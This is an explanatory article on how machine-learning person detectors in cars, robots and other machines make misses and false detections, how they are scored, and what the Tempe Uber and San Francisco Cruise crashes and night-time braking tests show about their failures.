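# Detecting people with machine learning in autonomous systems: errors, safety standards and runtime monitoring

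## What does a person detector do, and what counts as an error?

A person detector is a computer program that marks the people in a camera image or other sensor reading, usually with a box around each one and a confidence score. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training, in which a computer adjusts millions of internal numbers until the output fits a large set of example images. Machines that move among people rely on detectors to slow down, steer away or stop at the right time. A missed detection (false negative) occurs when the detector fails to report a person who is present. A ghost detection (false positive) occurs when it reports a person where there is none. A missed detection can injure someone by leading to a collision, and a ghost detection can do so by, for example, making a vehicle stop suddenly in traffic.

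Most of the research is on cars, from emergency brakes that back up a human driver to taxis with no driver. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A driverless train has to detect people on the track from much further away than a car does, because it takes so long to stop. Factory robots share floor space with workers. Tractors and excavators operate around people who crouch, carry things and move out of sight behind the machine. Drones view people from above, where mostly the head and shoulders are visible.

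### From camera frame to brakes

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes its whole design. When the radar picks up an object ahead, the system calculates how long the car will take to hit it if both keep their present course. If the answer is less than four seconds (about 78 metres at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h), the latest camera image goes to the detector, which typically takes 22 milliseconds to look for a pedestrian. If it finds one, further checks compare the image with the training data and apply a few common-sense rules to reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes, the car brakes at full power. Because the detector runs only after the radar picks up an object, it never looks for a person the radar misses.

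Other machines start with the camera. The powered wheelchair in *A Hybrid Multi-Goal Path Planning Framework for Powered Wheelchairs in Dynamic Environments* (2026) has two cameras that record depth as well as colour. A detector draws a box around each person in the colour images, the depth readings inside each box give the person's position in the room, and successive positions give their speed. The route planner then avoids an ellipse around each person that extends at least 40 to 50 centimetres from its centre. The position estimates were off by at most 18 centimetres, so the ellipse is large enough to allow for a slightly misplaced box, but if the detector misses a person, the planner has no ellipse to avoid.

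To work out a person's speed, software must track them by matching the boxes in one frame with those in the next and treating each set of matched boxes as one person with a path. A tracker can also continue a person's path through a frame or two in which the detector missed them. Some driving systems have no separate detection and tracking stages. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) describes "end-to-end" designs that go straight from raw sensor data to steering commands. Such a design need not produce a list of people for a tester to compare with the people actually present.

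### Where the boxes come from

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, examined two well-known detector designs, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, stage by stage to find out how misses arise. A network first turns the pixels into maps of visual features. The detector then lays out candidate boxes. For a 640 by 480 pixel image, RetinaNet starts from 163,206 candidates, while Faster R-CNN narrows its candidates to 1,000. One small network shifts and resizes each candidate to fit the object inside it, and another gives it a confidence score for every category, including "background". The detector discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold, which its engineers choose. Several overlapping boxes usually survive for each person, so the detector then keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes those that overlap it heavily.

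The detector can miss a person at any of these stages after the first. There may be no candidate box that covers them, or resizing may move a good box off them. The scoring network may classify them as background or as another category. The final clean-up can delete a well-placed box because a badly placed box nearby scored higher. People often read the score as a probability, and Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* describes it as a measure of how likely the category is to be correct. But these designs don't guarantee that boxes with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

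### No written definition of a person

For most safety software, an engineer can write down in advance what the right output is, but nobody has managed this for "person". Salay and colleagues argue that rules capture such everyday human categories only in part and that examples have to supply the rest of the definition. A few rules are useful; for example, a detector can safely reject a "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. Dictionary definitions are less useful, since they can exclude people a detector must find. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out anyone in a wheelchair.

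Developers therefore use the training data in place of a definition. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues say in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* that they did this for a factory robot arm that has to stop for workers but keep going for driverless carts. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that a training set is "not an adequate substitute for a specification", and that relying on one proves little, because any set of examples is incomplete and the dangerous situations tend to be the rare ones. Kurzidem's team is describing what developers do, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

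The examples also reflect the human labellers' decisions. By a common convention, for example, a cyclist waiting at a traffic light is labelled a pedestrian if one foot is on the ground and a rider if both feet are on the bike, but in many photographs the foot is out of sight. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, conclude that no finite set of rules will cover every case, and that longer instructions cause further errors because labellers forget them.

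Labellers also overlook people, and when a detector finds someone they missed, the test counts the detection as false. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI, a standard collection of street images. It replaced "Is this a pedestrian?" with two easier questions (is it a real human, and what is it doing?) and put each to 11 people. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. A follow-up, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), covered all seven of KITTI's object types and raised the number of labelled objects from 39,597 to 63,348. That increase somewhat overstates the problem, because many of the added objects were tiny or lay in areas that the original labellers had deliberately skipped. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the new labellers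 largely agreed, the missing labels came to 2.4% of the original total.

### Hits, misses and ghosts

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with the labellers' boxes. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Shifting one of two identical boxes sideways by a third of its width gives an IoU of exactly 0.5. The survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives 0.5 as the typical cut-off, and 0.75 for tests that require tighter boxes. A detection is a true positive if its IoU with a labelled person's box reaches the cut-off and no other detection has already been matched to that person. A detection with no match is a false positive,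 and a labelled person with no match is a false negative.

This way of scoring boxes can mislead. In one SMIRK test image, the detector boxed a real pedestrian, but the labelled box was much larger, probably because of a single pixel of the person below the visible arm. The IoU was 0.3, so the test recorded a false positive, even though braking would have been the right response. Borg and colleagues found this so confusing for newcomers that they use "false positive" only for scoring boxes and call an unwarranted stop "ghost braking". SMIRK's tests count a poorly fitting box around a real person as one false positive, but *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023), which covers checking a person detector while it runs, counts the same box as both a false positive and a false negative.

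Two ratios summarise the counts. Recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real people:

Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Neither ratio uses true negatives, the places where the detector correctly reports nobody. In a medical test, each healthy patient with a negative result is a true negative. True negatives can't be counted this way in an image because, as *Defect Detection in Photolithographic Patterns Using Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out, there are infinitely many boxes that a detector should not draw. Counting only RetinaNet's 163,206 candidates would make the number finite, but a detector that reported nobody in a frame with ten people would still be right about more than 99% of the candidates.

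Testers therefore count ghosts per image or per hour. SMIRK's limit is 0.1% per image, or one in a thousand images. That sounds strict, but at ten frames a second a detector that ran on every frame could produce 36 ghosts an hour and stay within it. (In SMIRK the radar has to report a collision course first, so far fewer would get near the brakes.)

### Choosing the threshold

The balance between misses and ghosts depends on the confidence threshold. In this invented example, the same detector runs twice on images that contain 100 people:

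| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People found | 90 | 95 |
| People missed | 10 | 5 |
| Ghosts | 5 | 30 |
| Recall | 90/100 = 90% | 95/100 = 95% |
| Precision | 90/95 = 94.7% | 95/125 = 76% |

Lowering the threshold halves the misses and multiplies the ghosts by six. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each error causes, which the detector's statistics don't measure. A common shortcut is to choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as Schwaiger and colleagues do. Here F1 is 0.92 at the higher threshold and 0.84 at the lower one. But F1 gives misses and ghosts equal weight, which is more appropriate for a benchmark than for a machine that can run someone over.

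SMIRK's developers instead chose a threshold to meet their limit on false positives. On one set of images, a threshold of 0.448 gave the permitted rate of 0.1%. On new images, the same threshold gave 0.21% within 80 metres, about twice the limit, and the detector met the limit only with a further check. Roughly half of those false positives were pyramids that the testers had placed as decoys, and the rest were children.

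A single threshold gives only one point on the curve, so researchers often test many. Schwirten and colleagues use a score that averages the miss rate (one minus recall) over a range of ghost rates. Training data also shift the curve. When Schwirten and colleagues removed the most ambiguous images from training, precision rose and recall fell slightly, most of all for partly hidden people.

### Errors that last

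A car at 70 km/h travels just under two metres between frames at ten frames a second. Missing a pedestrian in one frame therefore matters little if the detector finds them in the next, but if it misses them for two seconds, the car travels 39 metres in that time. SMIRK's requirements reflect this by limiting repeated misses. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.

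Giving a mediocre detector more frames of the same person does not necessarily make it a good one. On a test set with many deliberately hard cases, Kurzidem and colleagues' detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people, or about 25%. At that rate, the chance of missing the same person in nine consecutive frames would be 0.2518 to the ninth power, about four in a million. Kurzidem and colleagues note that this calculation holds only if the frames are statistically independent. One of the people their system had difficulty detecting was bending down to tie a shoe. Nine consecutive frames of that person are nearly the same picture, so a detector that fails on one will probably fail on all nine.

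Safety engineers distinguish random failures, which happen by chance, as when a part wears out, from systematic failures, which recur whenever their cause does. In a detector, a miss behaves like a random failure when sensor noise pushes a borderline score below the threshold, and combining several frames helps. It helps much less when the detector misses the person tying a shoe. That miss comes from a functional insufficiency, a limit in what a system can do even when it is working correctly. Ghosts can be systematic too, since a life-size figure on a poster looks like a person in every frame.

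Random and systematic errors are harder to tell apart in a person detector than in hardware. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same image, so the randomness comes from what the camera happens to record.

### The conditions that count

An error rate also depends on where and when it was measured. Engineers therefore state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard definition for vehicles, which covers surroundings, geography, time of day and road type. The draft UN regulations required manufacturers to describe these as well as weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle has to detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then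 hand over to a driver or bring itself to a safe state.

Limits can apply to the people as well as the place. Fraunhofer suggests, as an example, restricting a detector to pedestrians who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away and less than half hidden. In the factory project, the ODD assumes that workers walk at no more than 1.6 metres a second. SMIRK's ODD covers only a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

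Within those limits, and within 80 metres, SMIRK's detector found 99.9% of the simulated pedestrians in its final test. The factory detector found 75% of real people in a test full of boxes, odd poses and covered bodies. The two figures cannot show which detector is better. SMIRK's requirements do not cover people who are sitting or lying down, so missing someone lying on the road would not lower its figure.

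## What happens when a machine misses a person, or reacts to one who is not there?

Investigators have published detailed timelines of two accidents in which a self-driving car hit a pedestrian, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. In both cases the car's sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, but the software then made errors in how it classified, tracked and responded to her.

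### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide, street-lit road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car was doing about 72 km/h, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the label affected the software's prediction of the object's path. The software combined the label (a vehicle normally follows its lane) with the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. An object labelled "other" had no expected destination, so the software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's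 way.

The woman's label changed again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
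| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

She was walking across the road the whole time, but until the last row the software never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the history that showed she was moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software still predicted that anything labeled a vehicle or a bicycle would follow its lane.

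Even the right label might not have been enough. The software gave pedestrians no expected destination unless they were near a crosswalk, and there was none here. It could predict a path from a pedestrian's movement, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian. Uber had good reason to expect people to cross in such places. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its test drivers told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from junctions.

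At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point where it hit her. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, which takes about 25 km/h off the speed every second, and had also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Even within those limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, ignoring any delay before the brakes responded, but the software had not predicted a collision.

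With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency. It then did nothing for one second, because Uber had programmed it to wait whenever an emergency required braking beyond the limits. During the pause, the software could check that the hazard was real and the driver could take over, although no alarm sounded to alert her. Uber said it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no hazard.

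The car covered nearly 19 metres during the pause. By the end of it, the braking that the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if that would only make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres away and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping within that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.5 metres per second squared (the speed squared divided by twice the distance). That was above Uber's limit of 7, but the Tempe police estimated that the car could have averaged about 9 on that road. Full braking at that moment might just have stopped the car in time, and would at least have made the impact much slower.

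The NTSB nevertheless named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing causes, reasoning that a system under development will fail to recognise things, so its developer has to add other safeguards.

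Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought their radars would interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, which favours Volvo. However, Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

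After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, and reported that the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This suggests that the sensors had recorded enough information for the software to avoid the crash. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied, so the result is little evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

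### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which looked for the technical causes. Cruise's funding is a reason to read both with care, and Smith (2024) noted when the law firm's report came out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines scattered through the two reports and drew harsher conclusions from the same facts.

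The taxi's software had been tracking the woman for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her, and had correctly labelled her a pedestrian. She had stepped onto the crosswalk against the signal, crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. While she was still in the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California requires drivers to slow down for people on a crosswalk.

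The software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them. But it compared each path only with the taxi's own route, and did not account for what would happen if the two collided.

The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof, and within a second the taxi was tracking her only intermittently. She landed in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres in front of the taxi and 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. At 0.25 seconds before impact, it commanded the car to brake and steer away because it had detected something in the road ahead. The taxi was still travelling at 30 km/h when it hit her.

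Exponent's summary for Cruise says that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. Koopman emphasizes that figure. The pedestrian landed at that moment, so a car that waited for her to enter its lane would have needed to react instantly. But the Nissan had hit her two seconds earlier, in full view of the taxi's cameras, and a car that began to brake then would have had plenty of room to stop.

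Exponent also estimated that a human driver would take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a person landing in the lane, and about as long again to stop, so most drivers would have hit her too. The taxi took about half a second to issue a braking command. That would be fast for a person, but Koopman says it is not especially fast for a computer.

There was no such excuse for what the taxi did next. The software chose its response to a collision based on which side of the car had made contact, which it inferred from the last known position of the object it had hit. The car's body had hidden all but the woman's raised leg from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, so the software placed her beside the taxi and registered a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the programmed response to a side collision was to pull over in the outermost lane.

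The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of a labelling error in its digital map, the software did not treat that lane as a place to stop. The taxi set off again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

One of the taxi's cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never labelled or tracked them. The taxi stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have driven on for 30 metres.

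Engineers call this kind of pull-over a minimal risk manoeuvre, an action that brings a system to a safe state when it can no longer be relied on to operate safely. Here, staying where it had first stopped would have been safer. Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. Exponent agrees that an alert human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

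Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging in their first meetings with regulators, but did not find that the staff had intended to mislead the regulators.

### Where each system failed

| | Tempe | San Francisco, before impact | San Francisco, after impact |
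|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Detected an object from 5.6 seconds before impact | Detected her throughout, sometimes only as an unknown object | Lidar view mostly blocked; legs visible to a camera |
| Classification | Never labelled her a pedestrian | Correct at first, then intermittent | No label |
| Tracking | Lost her earlier positions with each new label | Intermittent after the Nissan hit her | Placed her beside the car |
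| Response | Waited one second, then did not brake hard | Ordered braking 0.25 seconds before impact | Pulled over with her underneath |

The Uber system never reported a person, so the usual scoring would count the woman as missed in every frame. But it did detect an object, and that could have been enough, because a car can detect that an object is moving into its lane without classifying it as a bicycle or a pedestrian. Cruise's software was better in this respect, since it braked for an object it could not identify.

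Labels mattered even less after the San Francisco impact, because Cruise's software responded to a collision with anything other than a large object or a motor vehicle as if it had hit a person. Exponent therefore concluded that the intermittent labelling had not contributed to the dragging but the wrong position had. A detector with higher recall would not have fixed the map or the rule that let the taxi move off without checking.

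The failures in both systems were functional insufficiencies, and neither investigation found a broken part. Exponent found no faults in the taxi's hardware or software that could have contributed, and Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on its last trip.

### Braking for nobody

The one-second pause in Tempe was meant to guard against false detections, but it made a miss more deadly. False detections are also dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash with the vehicle behind, whose driver sees a clear road ahead and does not expect the car to brake.

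In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), from Intel and the driving-technology company Mobileye, estimated the danger from ghosts (detections of things that are not there) on a German motorway. They started from the premise that most ghosts are harmless. A ghost in the next lane, for example, may not change what the car does. A ghost can cause a crash only if it triggers an emergency manoeuvre and another vehicle is too close to respond in time.

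In the paper's example, two cars are travelling at 130 km/h, one behind the other, when a ghost makes the front car brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the ghost lasts one second, a severe collision follows only if the second car is less than 20 metres behind, which is just over half a second of driving at that speed. A collision is severe under the paper's definition when the two speeds differ by more than 30 km/h, and one second of such braking slows the front car by about 29 km/h. A longer ghost creates a bigger difference, so it endangers vehicles further back.

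The team concluded that ghosts matter much less than misses on motorways, and left ghosts out of the rest of its calculations. This is reasonable for brief ghosts and severe crashes, but the result applies only to cars following one another in a lane. It also leaves out minor rear-end collisions, and the team acknowledges that its severity estimate ignores secondary crashes, which are often worse. Ghosts aren't always brief, either, since one caused by a poster can last as long as the poster is in view.

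According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. Ghost braking might explain some of them, but so might cautious driving or inattention by the drivers behind. Uber's records don't separate these causes, so they don't show how many of the 25 crashes involved ghost braking.

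From December 2018, Uber's cars no longer paused before braking in an emergency, and they could brake even if this would only soften the impact. Uber told the NTSB that hard braking for false alarms had not increased. But by August 2019 it had tested the change only at up to 40 km/h, on a one-mile loop near its headquarters, and it had made many other changes at the same time. It is unclear whether the result would hold at the speed of the Tempe crash.

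### When people switch the protection off

Ghost detections can also do harm by making people stop trusting a system. The best evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which detects the ground rather than people. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how it takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, rolls it level and pulls it up. In May 2016 it saved a student F-16 pilot who had passed out in a tight turn. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

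The pilot can turn the system off. In a psychological study of its introduction, one pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up", in which the aircraft pulled up with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to do so. The developers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". Preventing collisions was the system's purpose, but they put it last because the system could not prevent any if pilots had switched it off.

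In 1995, researchers tested when pilots would accept an automatic recovery by having them fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the developers settled on a margin of 1.5 seconds. Pilots would not regard the system as a nuisance if it intervened with less than that left before the last possible moment to recover.

Uber's pause had a similar purpose, but it began only when avoiding the collision already required braking beyond the system's limits, and it used up most of the remaining time. The aircraft system waits while there is still time to recover and acts before that time runs out.

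### Why the balance differs between machines

How readily a machine should react depends on the harm that each error does. Suppose that there is a probability *p* that a person is in the way, that failing to stop for a real person does an amount of harm *M*, and that stopping for a ghost does an amount *G*. If stopping would prevent the harm to the person, it is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *G*

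which is the same as

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *M*)

If missing a person is 999 times as harmful as reacting to one who is not there, the machine should stop even when the chance that someone is there is only one in a thousand. If a miss is nine times as harmful, it should stop at one in ten. The same detector therefore needs different settings in machines where the relative harm of these errors differs. Engineers cannot use these probabilities directly as confidence thresholds, however, because a detector's score may not be a true probability.

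Hobbs and colleagues contrast the aircraft system with the doors of a lift. If the door sensor misses a person, the doors can close on them. If it reports a ghost, the doors stay open and the passengers are delayed or, at worst, have to take the stairs. For the lift, *G* is tiny, so the sensor should react to almost anything. In the aircraft, a needless fly-up interrupts the flight and may lead the pilot to turn off a system that would have saved a life later. That future loss is part of *G*, so the aircraft system has to keep its false alarms very rare.

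When a factory robot arm stops for a person who is not there, the main harm is usually lost production, since the arm has no traffic behind it as a braking car might. But frequent false stops can do more harm, because staff who are tired of them may be tempted to bypass the detector.

It also matters whether the machine can stop safely. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can come to rest in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep moving, for instance by circling. Stopping a car in a fast lane with a lorry close behind is dangerous, while stopping it on an empty street delays it by a few seconds. *G* therefore changes from moment to moment, and a single fixed threshold will be too cautious in some traffic and not cautious enough in the rest.

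A car can reduce the problem by reacting early and gently. At 3.9 seconds before the Tempe impact, Uber's software had detected an object but had not classified it consistently. If the car had then braked at 2 metres per second squared, roughly what a driver might use for a red light, it would have reached the woman's path about a second later than it did, and at 37 km/h instead of 63. The extra second might also have helped her get out of the way. In the 17 simulated variations in which Volvo's emergency brake prevented the crash, slowing the car gave the woman time to walk clear. If nobody had been there, gentle braking would have required a driver behind to respond to a car losing about 7 km/h each second.

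## Which people do detectors miss, and which misses matter?

Kurzidem and colleagues looked for situations in which their factory detector might miss a worker, and found three kinds. Something may hide part of the person, such as a box they are carrying (occlusion). The person may be in an unusual pose, such as crouching or lying on the floor. Or they may be wearing unusual clothing, such as a fire protection suit. Unusual poses and clothing cause trouble because most training images show people standing or walking in ordinary clothes. Tests on street photographs and with production cars give an idea of how much these factors matter, and add darkness, rain and distance to the list.

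### Partly hidden people and awkward poses

Detectors miss far more people when more than about a third of the body is hidden. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists published results for ten detectors on CityPersons, a standard set of daytime street photographs. One of them, CSP, had an average miss rate of 7.3% for people who were at least 90% visible, 10.4% for those 65 to 90% visible, and 49.3% for those less visible than that. The best of the ten still missed about a third of the least visible group.

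Which part of the body is hidden also seems to matter. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 34,720 images from 31 European cities. The images contain 194,909 pedestrians, each with labels for 17 points on the body. Hidden legs raised miss rates more than a hidden head or upper body did. For one detector, ALFNet, the miss rate was about 30 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden, compared with about 4 points higher when the nose was hidden.

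That comparison is not quite fair, because a nose is hidden whenever somebody faces away from the camera, while a hidden ankle often means a car or a wall covers much of the person. The result may therefore depend on how much of the body is hidden as well as which part. Either way, it is a concern on city streets, because parked cars hide the legs first.

The detectors also missed people more often when they stood with their legs together, kept their arms straight or appeared side-on. Side-on misses are the most worrying, because a person crossing the road in front of a car usually appears side-on. The categories don't separate out people who are crouching or lying down, the poses that worried Kurzidem's team, so the results don't show how much worse detectors do on them.

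The choice of detector made more difference than most of these factors. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, ALFNet missed 44% of all the pedestrians and Cascade R-CNN missed 8%. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased ALFNet's miss rate from 34% to 61%, but Cascade R-CNN's only from 6% to 11%.

### Darkness, rain and distance

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street photographs. They later revised the paper and some of its conclusions, and the figures here are from the revision unless otherwise stated. On average, the detectors missed 19% of adults by day and 38% at night. They missed 29% in rain and 18% in dry weather.

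Those averages combine two very different groups of detectors. In the rain, miss rates for adults changed by little more than one percentage point for the four general-purpose detectors, which recognise many kinds of object, but rose by 20 to 27 points for the four specialised for pedestrians. The pattern was similar in darkness, where the miss rate rose from 4.5% to 6.8% for the general-purpose Cascade R-CNN and from 29% to 63% for the specialised CSP. Differences in training data may explain some of the gap between the groups. The rain results are less certain than the night ones because only 277 of the images showed rain.

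Detectors miss distant people more often because a person further away covers fewer pixels. Feifel's team trained four network designs and tested them on clearly visible people. Average miss rates were 3.8% to 5.2% for people within roughly 22 metres and 9.0% to 12.4% for those further away.

Production cars have become better at braking for pedestrians in the dark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars sold in the United States, gave its top rating to only 4 of the first 23 vehicles in its night test (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022). The motoring organisation AAA drove four models at a dummy crossing an unlit track at night, and compared the results with its earlier tests of the 2019 versions. According to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the 2019 cars hit the dummy in all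 16 runs without slowing, while the 2024 and 2025 cars avoided it in 12 of 20. The Toyota Camry avoided it in all five of its runs and the Chevrolet Malibu in only one.

### The reflective-clothing test

Reflective strips on the wrists, knees and other joints help human drivers quickly recognise the moving pattern as a person walking. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of the IIHS tested whether the strips also help automatic brakes. They drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips.

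Over 167 runs, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy 84% of the time, the Mazda CX-5 88% and the Subaru Forester 2%. This table shows how much the cars slowed on average before impact when using dipped headlights. Each cell gives figures for no street lighting, 10 lux and 20 lux, in that order. US authorities recommend 20 lux for crosswalks.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0%, 9%, 39% | 30%, 31%, 84% |
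| White | 0%, 95%, 62% | 38%, 33%, 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0%, 0%, 0% | 53%, 58%, 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with strips, even under lighting in which both had slowed for a dummy in plain black clothes. The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one, so the strips don't make every system fail. Kidd and Spivey suggest that bright strips on black cloth may have looked like separate pieces instead of a whole human figure, but they did not have access to the cars' software and say the cause is unclear.

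Honda called the test "non-standard", according to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people in reflective garb* (2025). That is true, but it is a weak defence. The CR-V had earned the second-highest rating in the standard night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Kidd and Spivey worry that standard dummies encourage manufacturers to design their systems around those dummies.

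A better objection is that road workers wear their strips on fluorescent fabric, not on black. AAA tested that combination later in 2025, with a high-visibility shirt and trousers that meet the strictest US clothing standard. Each car made five runs at night in each outfit:

| Car | Avoided dummy in ordinary clothes | Avoided dummy in high-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
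| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Across all four cars, successes rose slightly with the high-visibility clothing, from 12 to 13. But the Accord neither warned the driver nor braked in any of its high-visibility runs, while it succeeded twice with the other outfit. With so few runs, that difference could be chance. Still, the Accord was the second Honda to fail to respond to a dummy in reflective clothing, and in daylight it stopped every time, whichever outfit the dummy wore.

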